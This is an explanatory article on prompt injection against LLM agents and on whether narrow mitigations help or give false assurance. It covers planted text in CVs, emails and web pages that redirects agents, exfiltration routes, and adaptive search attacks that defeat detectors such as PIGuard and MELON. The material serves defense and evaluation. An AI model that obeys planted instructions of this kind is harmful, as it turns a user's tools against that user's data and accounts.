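# Do narrow mitigations for one prompt injection vector help or mislead?

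## What prompt injection is and what counts as a narrow mitigation

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by predicting how a given text continues. An attacker plants text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. Four years later, the attack still ranks first in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026). Practitioners have ranked it first three years in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

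Developers have responded to prompt injection with many partial fixes. A typical fix blocks a single attack route, or a few known attacks, and changes nothing else. Some security specialists think such fixes make a system look safer than it is, and that this false impression is itself harmful. Others regard them as ordinary layers of protection, each of which stops some attacks. Part of the disagreement arises because people use both "vector" and "mislead" to mean several different things.

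### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence usually starts with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and any material the task requires, such as an email, a web page or a file. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. This procedure does not distinguish instructions from material to work on.

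In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool. The tool's model is instructed to score CVs against a job's requirements. If a candidate hides a sentence asking for approval in their CV, the model may approve them because of it, even though the sentence is part of the data.

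Models do keep to the developer's and the user's instructions most of the time. Training gives them a strong tendency to do so. But a tendency is not a boundary, and the attacker gets to choose the text that tests it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data. (Database programmers can fix in advance which part of a query is a command, but natural language has no grammar that would allow it.)

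The consequences of prompt injection grew when developers gave models tools. An agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out a task, for example by reading mail, browsing or running code. An agent that follows planted text may send messages, delete data or make payments, whereas a chatbot would write a bad answer. David C says the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration with the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email in the inbox led the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI had found the weakness with its own automated attacker and used the finding to harden the product.

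In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the injected instructions, usually to get around restrictions the developer has set. In indirect injection, the instructions are in content the model reads while it works, so the user is typically the victim and may never see them. Indirect injection is the more serious kind for agents because they read so much text written by strangers. OpenAI lists attachments, calendar invitations, forums and arbitrary web pages among the places where an agent may encounter such text.

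### Three meanings of "vector"

Suppose an office manager has connected an assistant to a mailbox, a web browser and a folder of shared files. Each morning it summarizes new mail, looks up suppliers' opening hours and updates a shared list. Someone outside the office wants to see the staff holiday calendar and plants text for the assistant to read, hoping it will give them the calendar.

People use "vector" to mean an attack's entry channel, its technique or its exit route. The entry channel is where the planted text comes in. Here it could be an email to the manager, a comment on a supplier's web page or a line in a shared file. The technique is how the attacker builds the text so that the model follows it. The text might pose as a notice from the IT department, sit inside an image, or read like a natural part of the morning's work. The exit route is how the harm leaves the system. The assistant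 might email the calendar, open a web link whose address contains the dates, or copy them into a file that outsiders can read.

A narrow mitigation blocks one vector, or a few known attacks, and leaves the others unaffected. "Vector" has three senses, so "narrow" does too, and a fix can be narrow in one sense and broad in another.

| Measure | Entry channels it covers | Techniques it covers | Exit routes it covers |
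|---|---|---|---|
| Strip invisible text from incoming mail | Mail only | Hidden text only | All |
| Train the model on fake IT notices | All | Mainly fake notices | All |
| Withdraw the permission to send mail | All | All | Mail only |
| Limit browsing to approved sites | Other web pages only | All | Links to other sites only |

Withdrawing the permission to send mail works whatever the attacker wrote and wherever the attacker put it, and a manager who only wanted summaries loses little. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same example: a tool that summarizes mail needs permission to read mail, not to send it. But an attacker can still extract the holiday calendar through a web link. A developer who announces that a product "now resists injection by email" tells readers about one column of the table and very little about the other two.

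### Four kinds of mitigation

Prompt wording means the developer marks outside content as data or tells the model to ignore any instructions in it. David C notes that Microsoft found this kind of marking makes injection harder, and that even simple tags around outside text can help.

Detectors are programs, often language models, that scan a system's input or output and block what looks like an attack. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes them as the most common mitigation but insufficient. A detector built on a language model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can inject instructions into the detector too.

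Training means that the developer exposes the model to many injection attempts and adjusts it until it keeps to the user's task.

A structural defense is a rule enforced outside the model that limits which actions or data flows are possible, whatever the model was told. David C recommends one that came from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The office assistant would then be unable to access the calendar or send email while it was reading a stranger's message.

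Narisetty and colleagues mainly distinguish structural mitigations from the other kinds. Wording, detection and training all work on the same stream of text that the attacker writes into, so none of them can guarantee a refusal. A fixed rule outside the model can, but only for what the rule covers, which may be little. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports two examples from a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at the security company Pillar Security. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands made the attacker's work easier because it already included the commands the attacker needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

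Willison's "lethal trifecta" is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's "rule of two" would let an agent have at most two of these in a session without human approval. Fogel said both ideas help limit the damage, but that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two present. The same ingredients make up what can be called exposure, meaning how much untrusted content, private data and freedom to act a user gives an agent.

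Most deployed products combine several kinds of mitigation so that one can stop attacks that another misses. This practice is called defense in depth.

### How testers score a fix

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice between the two matters because a scenario may allow many attempts. Narisetty and colleagues repeat figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, under attack in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The same model therefore looks much safer when only the single-attempt figure is reported.

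A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that somebody wrote before examining the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attempt in response to the defense or to earlier failures. Narisetty and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows how the system and its defenses work, and can try again as often as necessary, but cannot alter the model or the rules around it. That seems a fair description of a determined outsider attacking a widely used product, though it may overstate what the attacker knows if the developer keeps the design secret. Tests also differ in coverage, the number of different kinds of attack they include. A static test with wide coverage can be more informative than an adaptive attack that keeps varying one idea.

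These numbers mean little without utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defense in place. An assistant that refuses to open any mail has an attack success rate of zero for mail, but it is useless to the office manager. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL, a structural defense that tracks where each piece of data came from, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

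### The two positions

The case against narrow mitigations is that they can mislead even when they help. If the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, a fix for one vector leaves that underlying weakness in place, and an attacker can reword the text or insert it elsewhere. The fix still scores well against the attacks it was built for, and people mistake that score for evidence that the system is safe.

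David C holds a version of this view. He is wary of any filter that looks for known bad phrases, since attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways, and he tells readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He says security teams have to accept a remaining risk that no product will remove, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. Narisetty and colleagues raise the same concern about testing. Earlier defenses scored well on static tests, which showed that they resisted a known set of attacks. Readers took this to mean that the defenses would resist attackers in general, until adaptive attacks broke twelve of them.

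People at OWASP have moved in this direction too. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, told the software security company ReversingLabs that three years ago it seemed developers could largely avoid prompt injection if they were careful enough, and that this proved false. The 2026 edition, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software firm Lumenize, agrees in principle but told ReversingLabs that he expects the industry to misread this advice. He thinks most security professionals who hear "contain the damage" will simply add one more control. If he is right, structural defenses can create the same false confidence as filters.

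OpenAI makes the fullest case on the other side, though it concedes the main premise. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI argues that defenders should therefore find attacks early, fix them fast and keep making attacks harder. Its automated attacker proposes an injection, runs it against a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and tries again. When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for ways to improve monitoring and other safeguards. Each round is narrow, and OpenAI relies on the combined effect of many rounds rather than on any single fix.

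Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo said that every mitigation lowers the probability of a successful attack without bringing it to zero. He was explaining why the risk still ranks first, but his point may also be the clearest premise for this position. If so, faulting one fix for leaving some attacks open holds it to a standard that no available measure meets.

Supporters of partial fixes can also point to OWASP's incident data, with some caution. For its 2026 list, the project gathered 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote of practitioners counted for the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be true, and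 it would mean that imperfect defenses are stopping many attacks. But the count could also be low because few criminals have tried injection yet, or because victims did not notice attacks or did not report them, and the records do not show which explanation is right.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. David C recommends techniques that make injection harder, Narisetty and colleagues grant that defenses inside the model have value as one layer, and OWASP, in Citadelo's reading, keeps prevention but ranks it below limits on what the model can reach if an injection succeeds. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need. The camps do differ on where further effort should go and, less openly, on whether anyone listens to the caveats.

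### Two claims inside "mislead"

False assurance occurs when a real but limited protection leads people to believe a system is safer than it is. Saying that narrow mitigations mislead in this way involves two claims that need different evidence.

The measurement claim is that a defense's measured protection overstates its real protection. Security researchers can test this directly by recording the attack success rate for one defense and one agent on a static test, then testing the same setup against an adaptive attacker or kinds of attack that the first test left out. A much higher success rate in the second test supports the claim for that defense, and a small increase counts against it. Attacks on products whose developers had already issued a fix are also evidence, but less controlled.

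The behavior claim is that people act on the overstatement. For example, a user might connect the agent to a bank account, a company might drop a manual check, or a developer might put off a structural defense because the filter seems to be working well. Attack success rates can't test this claim. Testing it requires observing what people do with and without a protection, or how they respond to modest and exaggerated descriptions of the same one. Fogel's remark that most organizations deploy agents faster than they can govern them fits the behavior claim but does not establish it, since competition and convenience could produce the same haste in organizations that don't overestimate their filters.

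A badly inflated score may change nobody's behavior, and an accurate one may still lead to trouble through risk compensation, taking more risk because one feels better protected. Suppose a fix halves the chance that any given planted email succeeds, and the office manager, knowing the correct figure, lets the assistant read three times as much mail from strangers. If the share of planted emails stays the same, the office can expect 50% more successful attacks than before the fix.

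## What closing one of several attack routes changes, in theory

Suppose the office assistant takes in outside text through email, web pages and shared files, and planted text succeeds 20% of the time in each. The developer then releases a fix that cuts the rate for email to 2% and leaves the other two unchanged. A test of email correctly shows a tenfold improvement for that channel, but the overall effect depends on the attackers. If they keep spreading their attempts evenly over the three channels, their success rate falls from 20% to 14%, the average of 2%, 20% and 20%. An attacker who can choose a channel will avoid email and still succeed 20% of the time.

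### The weakest class sets the result

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, put the case of the choosing attacker in general terms. Their paper presents a program that attacks agents automatically and looks for as many different weaknesses as it can find. To explain why variety matters, they sort attacks into classes and write R_c for a target's survival against the best attacker who may use only class c. One working class is enough to break the target, so its true robustness is the lowest R_c of all. A test that covers only some classes reports the lowest R_c among those, and the minimum of a part can never be below the minimum of the whole:

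lowest R_c among the tested classes ≥ lowest R_c among all classes

The test therefore overstates robustness unless it includes the weakest class. In the office example, the fix raised survival from 80% to 98% for email and left it at 80% for the other two channels, so testing only email gives 98% when the true figure is still 80%.

Damianakis and Psounis define their classes by technique and offer the formula only as an illustration. It applies equally well to entry channels or exit routes, as long as the attacker is free to choose among them. It also requires the best possible attacker in each class, which no test can supply. For instance, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one technique. The best possible general attacker would have done at least as well as the restricted one, because it could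 have used the same technique.

A narrow fix helps against an attacker who can choose among routes when it strengthens the weakest one. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) drew the attacks on a safe as a tree whose branches are alternative ways in, each with a price. Without special equipment, the cheapest was to bribe the person who knew the combination, at $20,000. Paying that person a better salary might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten them instead.

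The salary increase still helps, but less than the new price of a bribe suggests. Likewise, if email had started at 40% and the other channels at 20%, lowering email to 20% would have halved the success rate of an attacker who chooses the channel, and lowering it further would have made no difference to that attacker. Schneier thought people often spend effort this way. He compared doubling the length of an encryption key, when easier attacks are available, to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

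### Attackers who choose and attackers who don't

The developer may go on to fix web pages and shared files. The table shows the office's situation as all three fixes are made. Its last column gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Channels cut from 20% to 2% | Attempts spread evenly | Attacker picks the best channel | Attacker tries each channel once |
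|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| One | 14% | 20% | 37% |
| Two | 8% | 20% | 23% |
| All three | 2% | 2% | 6% |

An attacker who knows the best channel loses nothing from the first two fixes and almost everything from the third. If the list of channels is finite, this supports OpenAI's case for many rounds of narrow fixes, because a round that looks useless by itself may be a necessary step towards the result in the last row. An attacker who doesn't know which channel is best, and must try them all, does worse after every fix.

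Critics of narrow mitigations assume an attacker who chooses among the available routes. Narisetty and colleagues describe such an attacker, who knows the defense and can retry without limit. Supporters assume, usually without saying so, that a fix leaves the mix of attacks roughly unchanged. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of programs that detect prompt injection, makes this assumption openly. Its attacker draws from a fixed distribution over six types of attack, gets no feedback from the detector and does not adapt. Jason Soroko claims that every mitigation lowers the probability of a successful attack. This follows arithmetically if the mix is fixed and includes attacks that the mitigation stops, but it is false if the attacker chooses the route and the mitigation misses the weakest one.

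Real attackers probably differ in whether they try another route when one is closed. Somebody who sends the same planted text to a hundred thousand inboxes will not redesign it because one office's assistant resisted, but somebody who wants this office's holiday calendar has a reason to try the supplier's web page next. Damianakis and Psounis call their attacker model deliberately permissive. Their attacker knows the user's current task and gets hundreds of attempts, while an outsider rarely knows how a company has set up its agent and risks discovery with each failure. They say their success rates do not estimate real-world risk.

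The mix can also change over time. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probabilities still apply to deliberate attacks, because the defender is uncertain about what will arrive even when the attacker is not. But they add that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. If attackers learn from one another, the 14% applies just after the fix, and the rate then drifts back towards 20%.

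### Safeguards on the same route

Few developers would offer a fix for one channel as their whole defense, so the usual reply to the worst-case argument is defense in depth. In Schneier's attack trees, an attacker can choose among alternative routes but must complete every required step on the chosen route, and each step adds effort. Safeguards on the same route work like required steps, and their combined effect depends on whether they fail on the same attacks.

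If two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, the second misses a tenth of the tenth that the first let through, which leaves 1%. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second stops nothing new and 10% still get through. Littlewood and Strigini give the general rule, using the example of two programs that detect intruders on a network:

joint miss rate = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

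The covariance is high when the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones B tends to miss. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, the product of their miss rates is 1%. A positive covariance can add up to nine percentage points, for a combined miss rate of 10%. A negative covariance can lower the combined rate to zero, which means each safeguard catches everything the other misses. A designer can therefore hope for better than independence, though Littlewood and Strigini say that even claims of independence are rarely correct. In reliability experiments, different programs written for the same job tended to fail on the same inputs, but combining them still gave much better results on average than using one.

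The difference between independent and overlapping failures grows with the number of layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than using one technique with a 1% failure rate. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different cases from the others. Real safeguards vary in how much their failures overlap. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested combinations of safeguards without an adaptive attacker. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. When one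 judge was paired with a set of fixed rules, 1.3% got past both, about what independence predicts.

Average scores don't show this kind of overlap. Suppose half of all attacks use hidden text and half use fake notices, and two filters each miss 2% of one type and 18% of the other, failing independently within each type. Both have an average miss rate of 10%. If both are weak on fake notices, together they miss 1.6% of all attacks but 3.2% of fake notices, which is the type an attacker who could choose would send. If one is weak on fake notices and the other on hidden text, together they miss about 0.4% of each type. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask testers to measure detectors by category of attack, and warn that the two detectors with the best individual scores may not make the best pair.

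Adding safeguards to one channel doesn't protect the others. If a second email safeguard stopped 90% of the remaining attacks, the success rate there would fall to 0.2%, but an attacker who chooses the channel would still succeed 20% of the time through a web page. A cruder measure that halved the rate in all three channels would lower every attacker's success rate to 10%, which is better than the email fix whether or not attackers choose their channel. A limit on exit routes can work this way because it applies wherever the planted text came in.

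### How much extra exposure cancels a fix

If each successful attack does about the same damage, expected harm is exposure multiplied by the success rate. Harm after a fix exceeds harm before it when

new exposure × new rate > old exposure × old rate

or, rearranged, when exposure grows by a larger factor than the old rate divided by the new one. For attackers who spread their attempts evenly, that break-even factor is 20 divided by 14, or 1.43. The office manager could let the assistant handle 43% more untrusted material and be no worse off than before the fix.

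A manager who has read only that the success rate is now 2% will calculate that exposure can rise tenfold before expected harm exceeds its original level. If the manager then raises exposure tenfold across all three channels, expected harm becomes seven times what it was (10 × 14 ÷ 20). Against an attacker who chooses the channel, the mitigation doesn't reduce expected harm, so any increase in exposure raises harm above its original level, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by ten.

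It also matters which channel the extra exposure comes through. Suppose 100 attempts used to arrive through each channel and 60 succeeded in total. After the fix, 42 succeed. If the manager now lets in ten times as much email but no more web pages or files, 20 of the 1,000 email attempts succeed and the other channels add 40, so the total is 60 again. The 2% figure is therefore a good guide to decisions about email, as long as attackers do not switch channels, but it misleads a manager who applies it to the whole assistant.

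The formula leaves out the damage each successful attack does and the benefits of exposure, either of which could matter more than the success rate. Connecting the assistant to a bank account, for example, raises the damage from each success without adding any untrusted text. People increase exposure because they get something for it, so a manager who knows the correct figure might sensibly accept somewhat more expected harm in return for much more finished work.

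### When an attack looks the same as an honest request

All these calculations assume that developers can keep lowering the success rate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that for some attacks developers can lower it only by also rejecting honest requests. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The wording is harmless, so whether the email is an attack depends on whether the approval really happened.

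They analyze such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and under what conditions it may be shared. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these that would, if true, justify the action. The attacker can also make no false claim about them and instead invent a good reason to act, such as an important client who is about to leave.

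Suppose an email asks the office assistant for the holiday calendar and says that the manager agreed to this by phone. In one version, the manager did agree, and in the other, a stranger made up the call. If the assistant has exactly the same evidence in both, it must send the calendar with the same probability, p, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

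Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are clear that the theorem is conditional. It does not prove that every deployment contains such a pair of situations, and a trustworthy check, such as asking the manager, can separate the two. In their abstract, they go further and suggest that an attacker "can always construct a context" in which a blocked action looks legitimate. They support this stronger claim with an informal argument that attackers can invent contexts without limit, while each verification method covers only some of them.

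They also ran an experiment in which an attacking model revised its emails until an assistant sent a message the user had not authorized. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. This shows that the assistant could not tell false permission from real permission. Another system might be able to, since many of the emails contained a forged message from the user, which a search of the user's sent mail might have exposed.

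The informal part of the argument is the part that helps critics of narrow mitigations. If contexts are open-ended and each check covers only a subset, a developer who closes routes one at a time may never reach the last row of the table. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer structural defenses, because it applies to every policy. For example, a fixed rule against sending out the calendar also blocks a colleague's genuine request.

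Supporters can point out that each new check makes some attacks distinguishable from honest requests, which is a real gain even if others remain. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that defenses are not futile, and one design they recommend is layered, with the model judging the context and a separate system verifying the claims. The theorem also doesn't account for frequency. The two error rates add up to 1 for a given pair of situations whether the office encounters it daily or once in ten years, so a developer can't use the theorem to estimate how much a particular fix will lower the overall success rate of attacks. If ambiguous requests are rare, the assistant can refer all of them to the manager with little disruption, but if they arrive all day, referring them removes much of the reason for having an assistant.

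## Tests of single defenses against fixed and adaptive attacks

Since 2025, several groups have tested the measurement claim by comparing how single defenses do against fixed and adaptive attacks. Most used the same benchmark. Their results support the claim for many of the defenses tested, but the size of the overstatement varies widely with the model behind the defense and how much the attacker knows.

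### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024. It places an agent in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service or office, and gives it working tools. It includes 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill or listing who is coming to an event. Each attack scenario pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to email an outside address. The attacker plants text in something the agent has to read for the user's task, such as the calendar entry for the event.

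The agent then carries out the task in the simulation, and a program checks whether it sent the email. If it did, the attack counts as successful, whatever the agent told the user. The program separately checks whether the agent finished the user's task, which gives the utility score.

AgentDojo's standard attack is a hand-written message that poses as an important instruction from the user and has a slot for the attacker's goal. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that a defense can score well against it by detecting superficial features of the wording. The message has been public since 2024, so a developer can train a detector on it and cut the attack's success rate to near zero without the detector learning much about attacks in general.

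### Twelve defenses, one at a time

The best-known comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They broke twelve defenses, a result that Narisetty and colleagues cite as a warning about static tests. Ten of the twelve target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

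The researchers attacked each defense separately, using whichever methods they expected to work best. On AgentDojo they mainly used a search program. One language model writes several candidate texts, the program tries them on the defended agent, and a second model scores each from 1 to 10 on how close it came to succeeding. The first model then receives the scores and the agent's responses and writes new candidates. The search could use up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios, and an attack counted as a success if any query worked.

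The table gives their results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can tell it from instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to planted text.

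| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
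| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The measurement claim fits MELON and PIGuard best. The search got past both in most scenarios, although the fixed results alone would suggest that they had solved the problem. The same happened to Meta-SecAlign, a model retrained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%.

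The two prompt-based defenses are a weaker example of fixed tests overstating a defense than the paper's summary suggests. Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks succeeded against these defenses as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. But the 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time without Spotlighting and 28% with it, so that test correctly showed that Spotlighting barely helped.

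A low score on a fixed test can also be due to the model alone. On GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defense. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense, 75% with PromptGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. So the fixed test could not distinguish Spotlighting, which seems to have helped, from PromptGuard, which seems to have done nothing. Ma and colleagues had the same problem with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defense. If a developer adds a filter to such a model and reports a rate near zero, that rate is mostly due to the model's own resistance.

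The table also shows that PIGuard more than tripled the median number of queries the search needed, from 13 to 46, not counting scenarios in which the search failed. This is a real obstacle for an attacker if each attempt costs money or risks discovery. But the agent completed only 39% of the user's tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it, because the detector also blocks harmless text. Some of the measured protection may come from the agent reading less text overall.

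### Five hundred people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges covering a range of models and defenses, and at least one person succeeded in each. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the people together succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%. However, the pooled result overstates how well individuals did. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

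Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, but most of their submissions still failed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4% succeeded against the same version with MELON. Some attacks got through MELON, but a supporter of partial fixes could reasonably emphasize how few did.

MELON did not help everywhere. On one setting of GPT-5, 2.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON and 1.9% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% without PromptGuard to 23.8% with it. PromptGuard may not have caused that increase, because people chose how often to try each challenge and may have learned on the undefended version what to send to the defended one. But these figures give no evidence that PromptGuard made attacks harder.

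Nasr and colleagues write that detectors are fairly easy to deploy and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", which makes them a useful but limited part of a broader defense. If the fixed attacks stand in for unsophisticated ones, their table supports this much better for some detectors than for others. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard stopped all of the fixed attacks and Protect AI stopped about half, but PromptGuard and Model Armor stopped hardly any.

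*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported similar results for eight defenses. According to Damianakis and Psounis, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each one. The attacks relied on access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders have when developers publish the weights, but not for the closed models behind most commercial assistants.

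### Attackers who know less

The search program of Nasr and colleagues had some large advantages, including access to a detector's confidence score after each attempt. Ma and colleagues built an attacker with far fewer. It has no information about the user's request or which defense the agent has, and its only feedback is how often its planted text worked. A language model uses this feedback to suggest why earlier texts failed and to write a new one. The attacker repeats this process for six rounds per target and keeps the best result. Ma and colleagues used it to test ten defenses on five models.

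On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one. It rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from the text before the agent reads it, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6% with the adaptive attack. A fixed-test result of 0% still overstates protection there, but by an amount that many companies would accept. Several structural defenses, such as CaMeL and Progent, resisted the attacks better than most of the filters.

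Ma and colleagues also compared user requests that spell out the whole action, such as changing an address to one given in the request, with open requests that leave the action to outside content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases with the fully specified requests and 54.2% with the open ones. When the agent has been asked to follow a list, planted text can pass as another item and may not look like an instruction to a detector. An office manager who asks an assistant to "deal with" the morning's mail is making an open request, so an average over all kinds of request would understate that office's risk.

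### Defenses that work on one benchmark only

A fixed test can mislead even if no attacker adapts. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *PIArena*, a platform for testing the same defense on different benchmarks, and found that many results did not carry over. PISanitizer, which cleans the text before the model reads it, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 42% to 7%. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, the rate was 37% without PISanitizer and 38% with it. PromptArmor, which also tries to remove planted text, brought the rate down to 6% on AgentDojo but made no difference on WASP.

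PromptGuard's results were the reverse, at 22% on AgentDojo and 2% on WASP. A developer who ran only AgentDojo would overrate PISanitizer and underrate PromptGuard. The WASP figures come from a simplified version, in which the model was given a single page and a second model judged whether the first had begun to follow the planted text. This simplification may explain some of the difference, but it probably doesn't explain why a defense would work well on one benchmark and have no effect on the other.

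Geng and colleagues also ran their own attacks on 13 sets of text tasks, such as answering questions and summarizing reports, with a small open model. Against PISanitizer, a fixed attack that combined several known tricks succeeded 4% of the time. A plain request with no tricks succeeded 11% of the time, presumably because PISanitizer looks for signs of trickery. An adaptive attack that rewrote its text after each failure succeeded 86% of the time.

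Three of these studies tested PIGuard against both fixed and adaptive attacks, so their results can be compared. Each cell gives the attack success rate without PIGuard, then with it.

| Study and model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, then 0% | 100%, then 71% |
| Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini | 0%, then 0% | 75%, then 49% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 43–88% depending on the request, then 0% | 52%, then 28% |
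| Geng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 72%, then 22% | 99%, then 79% |

The studies used different tasks and attackers, so only the two figures within a cell can be compared, not figures from different rows. Wherever the fixed attack worked at all, PIGuard cut its successes by at least two thirds, but it cut those of adaptive attacks by only a fifth to just under half. The fixed tests therefore overstated PIGuard's protection in each of these cases. Critics who say that adaptive attacks "broke" PIGuard are right that it did not deliver the promised near-total protection, but an agent is still safer with it.

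*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate of how much tests with fixed attacks overstate a defense's protection. It compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of seven defenses, using two small open models. The adaptive attacks' success rate was higher by 20.1 percentage points on one model and 11.5 on the other, an average of 15.8. However, the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they describe as a vulnerable subset. If those cases were easier to attack to begin with, some of the 15.8 points reflect the choice of cases.

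### Counting weaknesses instead of successes

An attack success rate does not show how many different weaknesses caused the successes. An agent that fails half the time because of one flaw is much easier to repair than one that fails as often because of fifty. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group based mainly at Google, describes a program the group built to find as many different weaknesses as possible. The program keeps a map of the paths by which outside text could travel through the agent's tools to a harmful result, tests untried paths, and returns to those that nearly worked.

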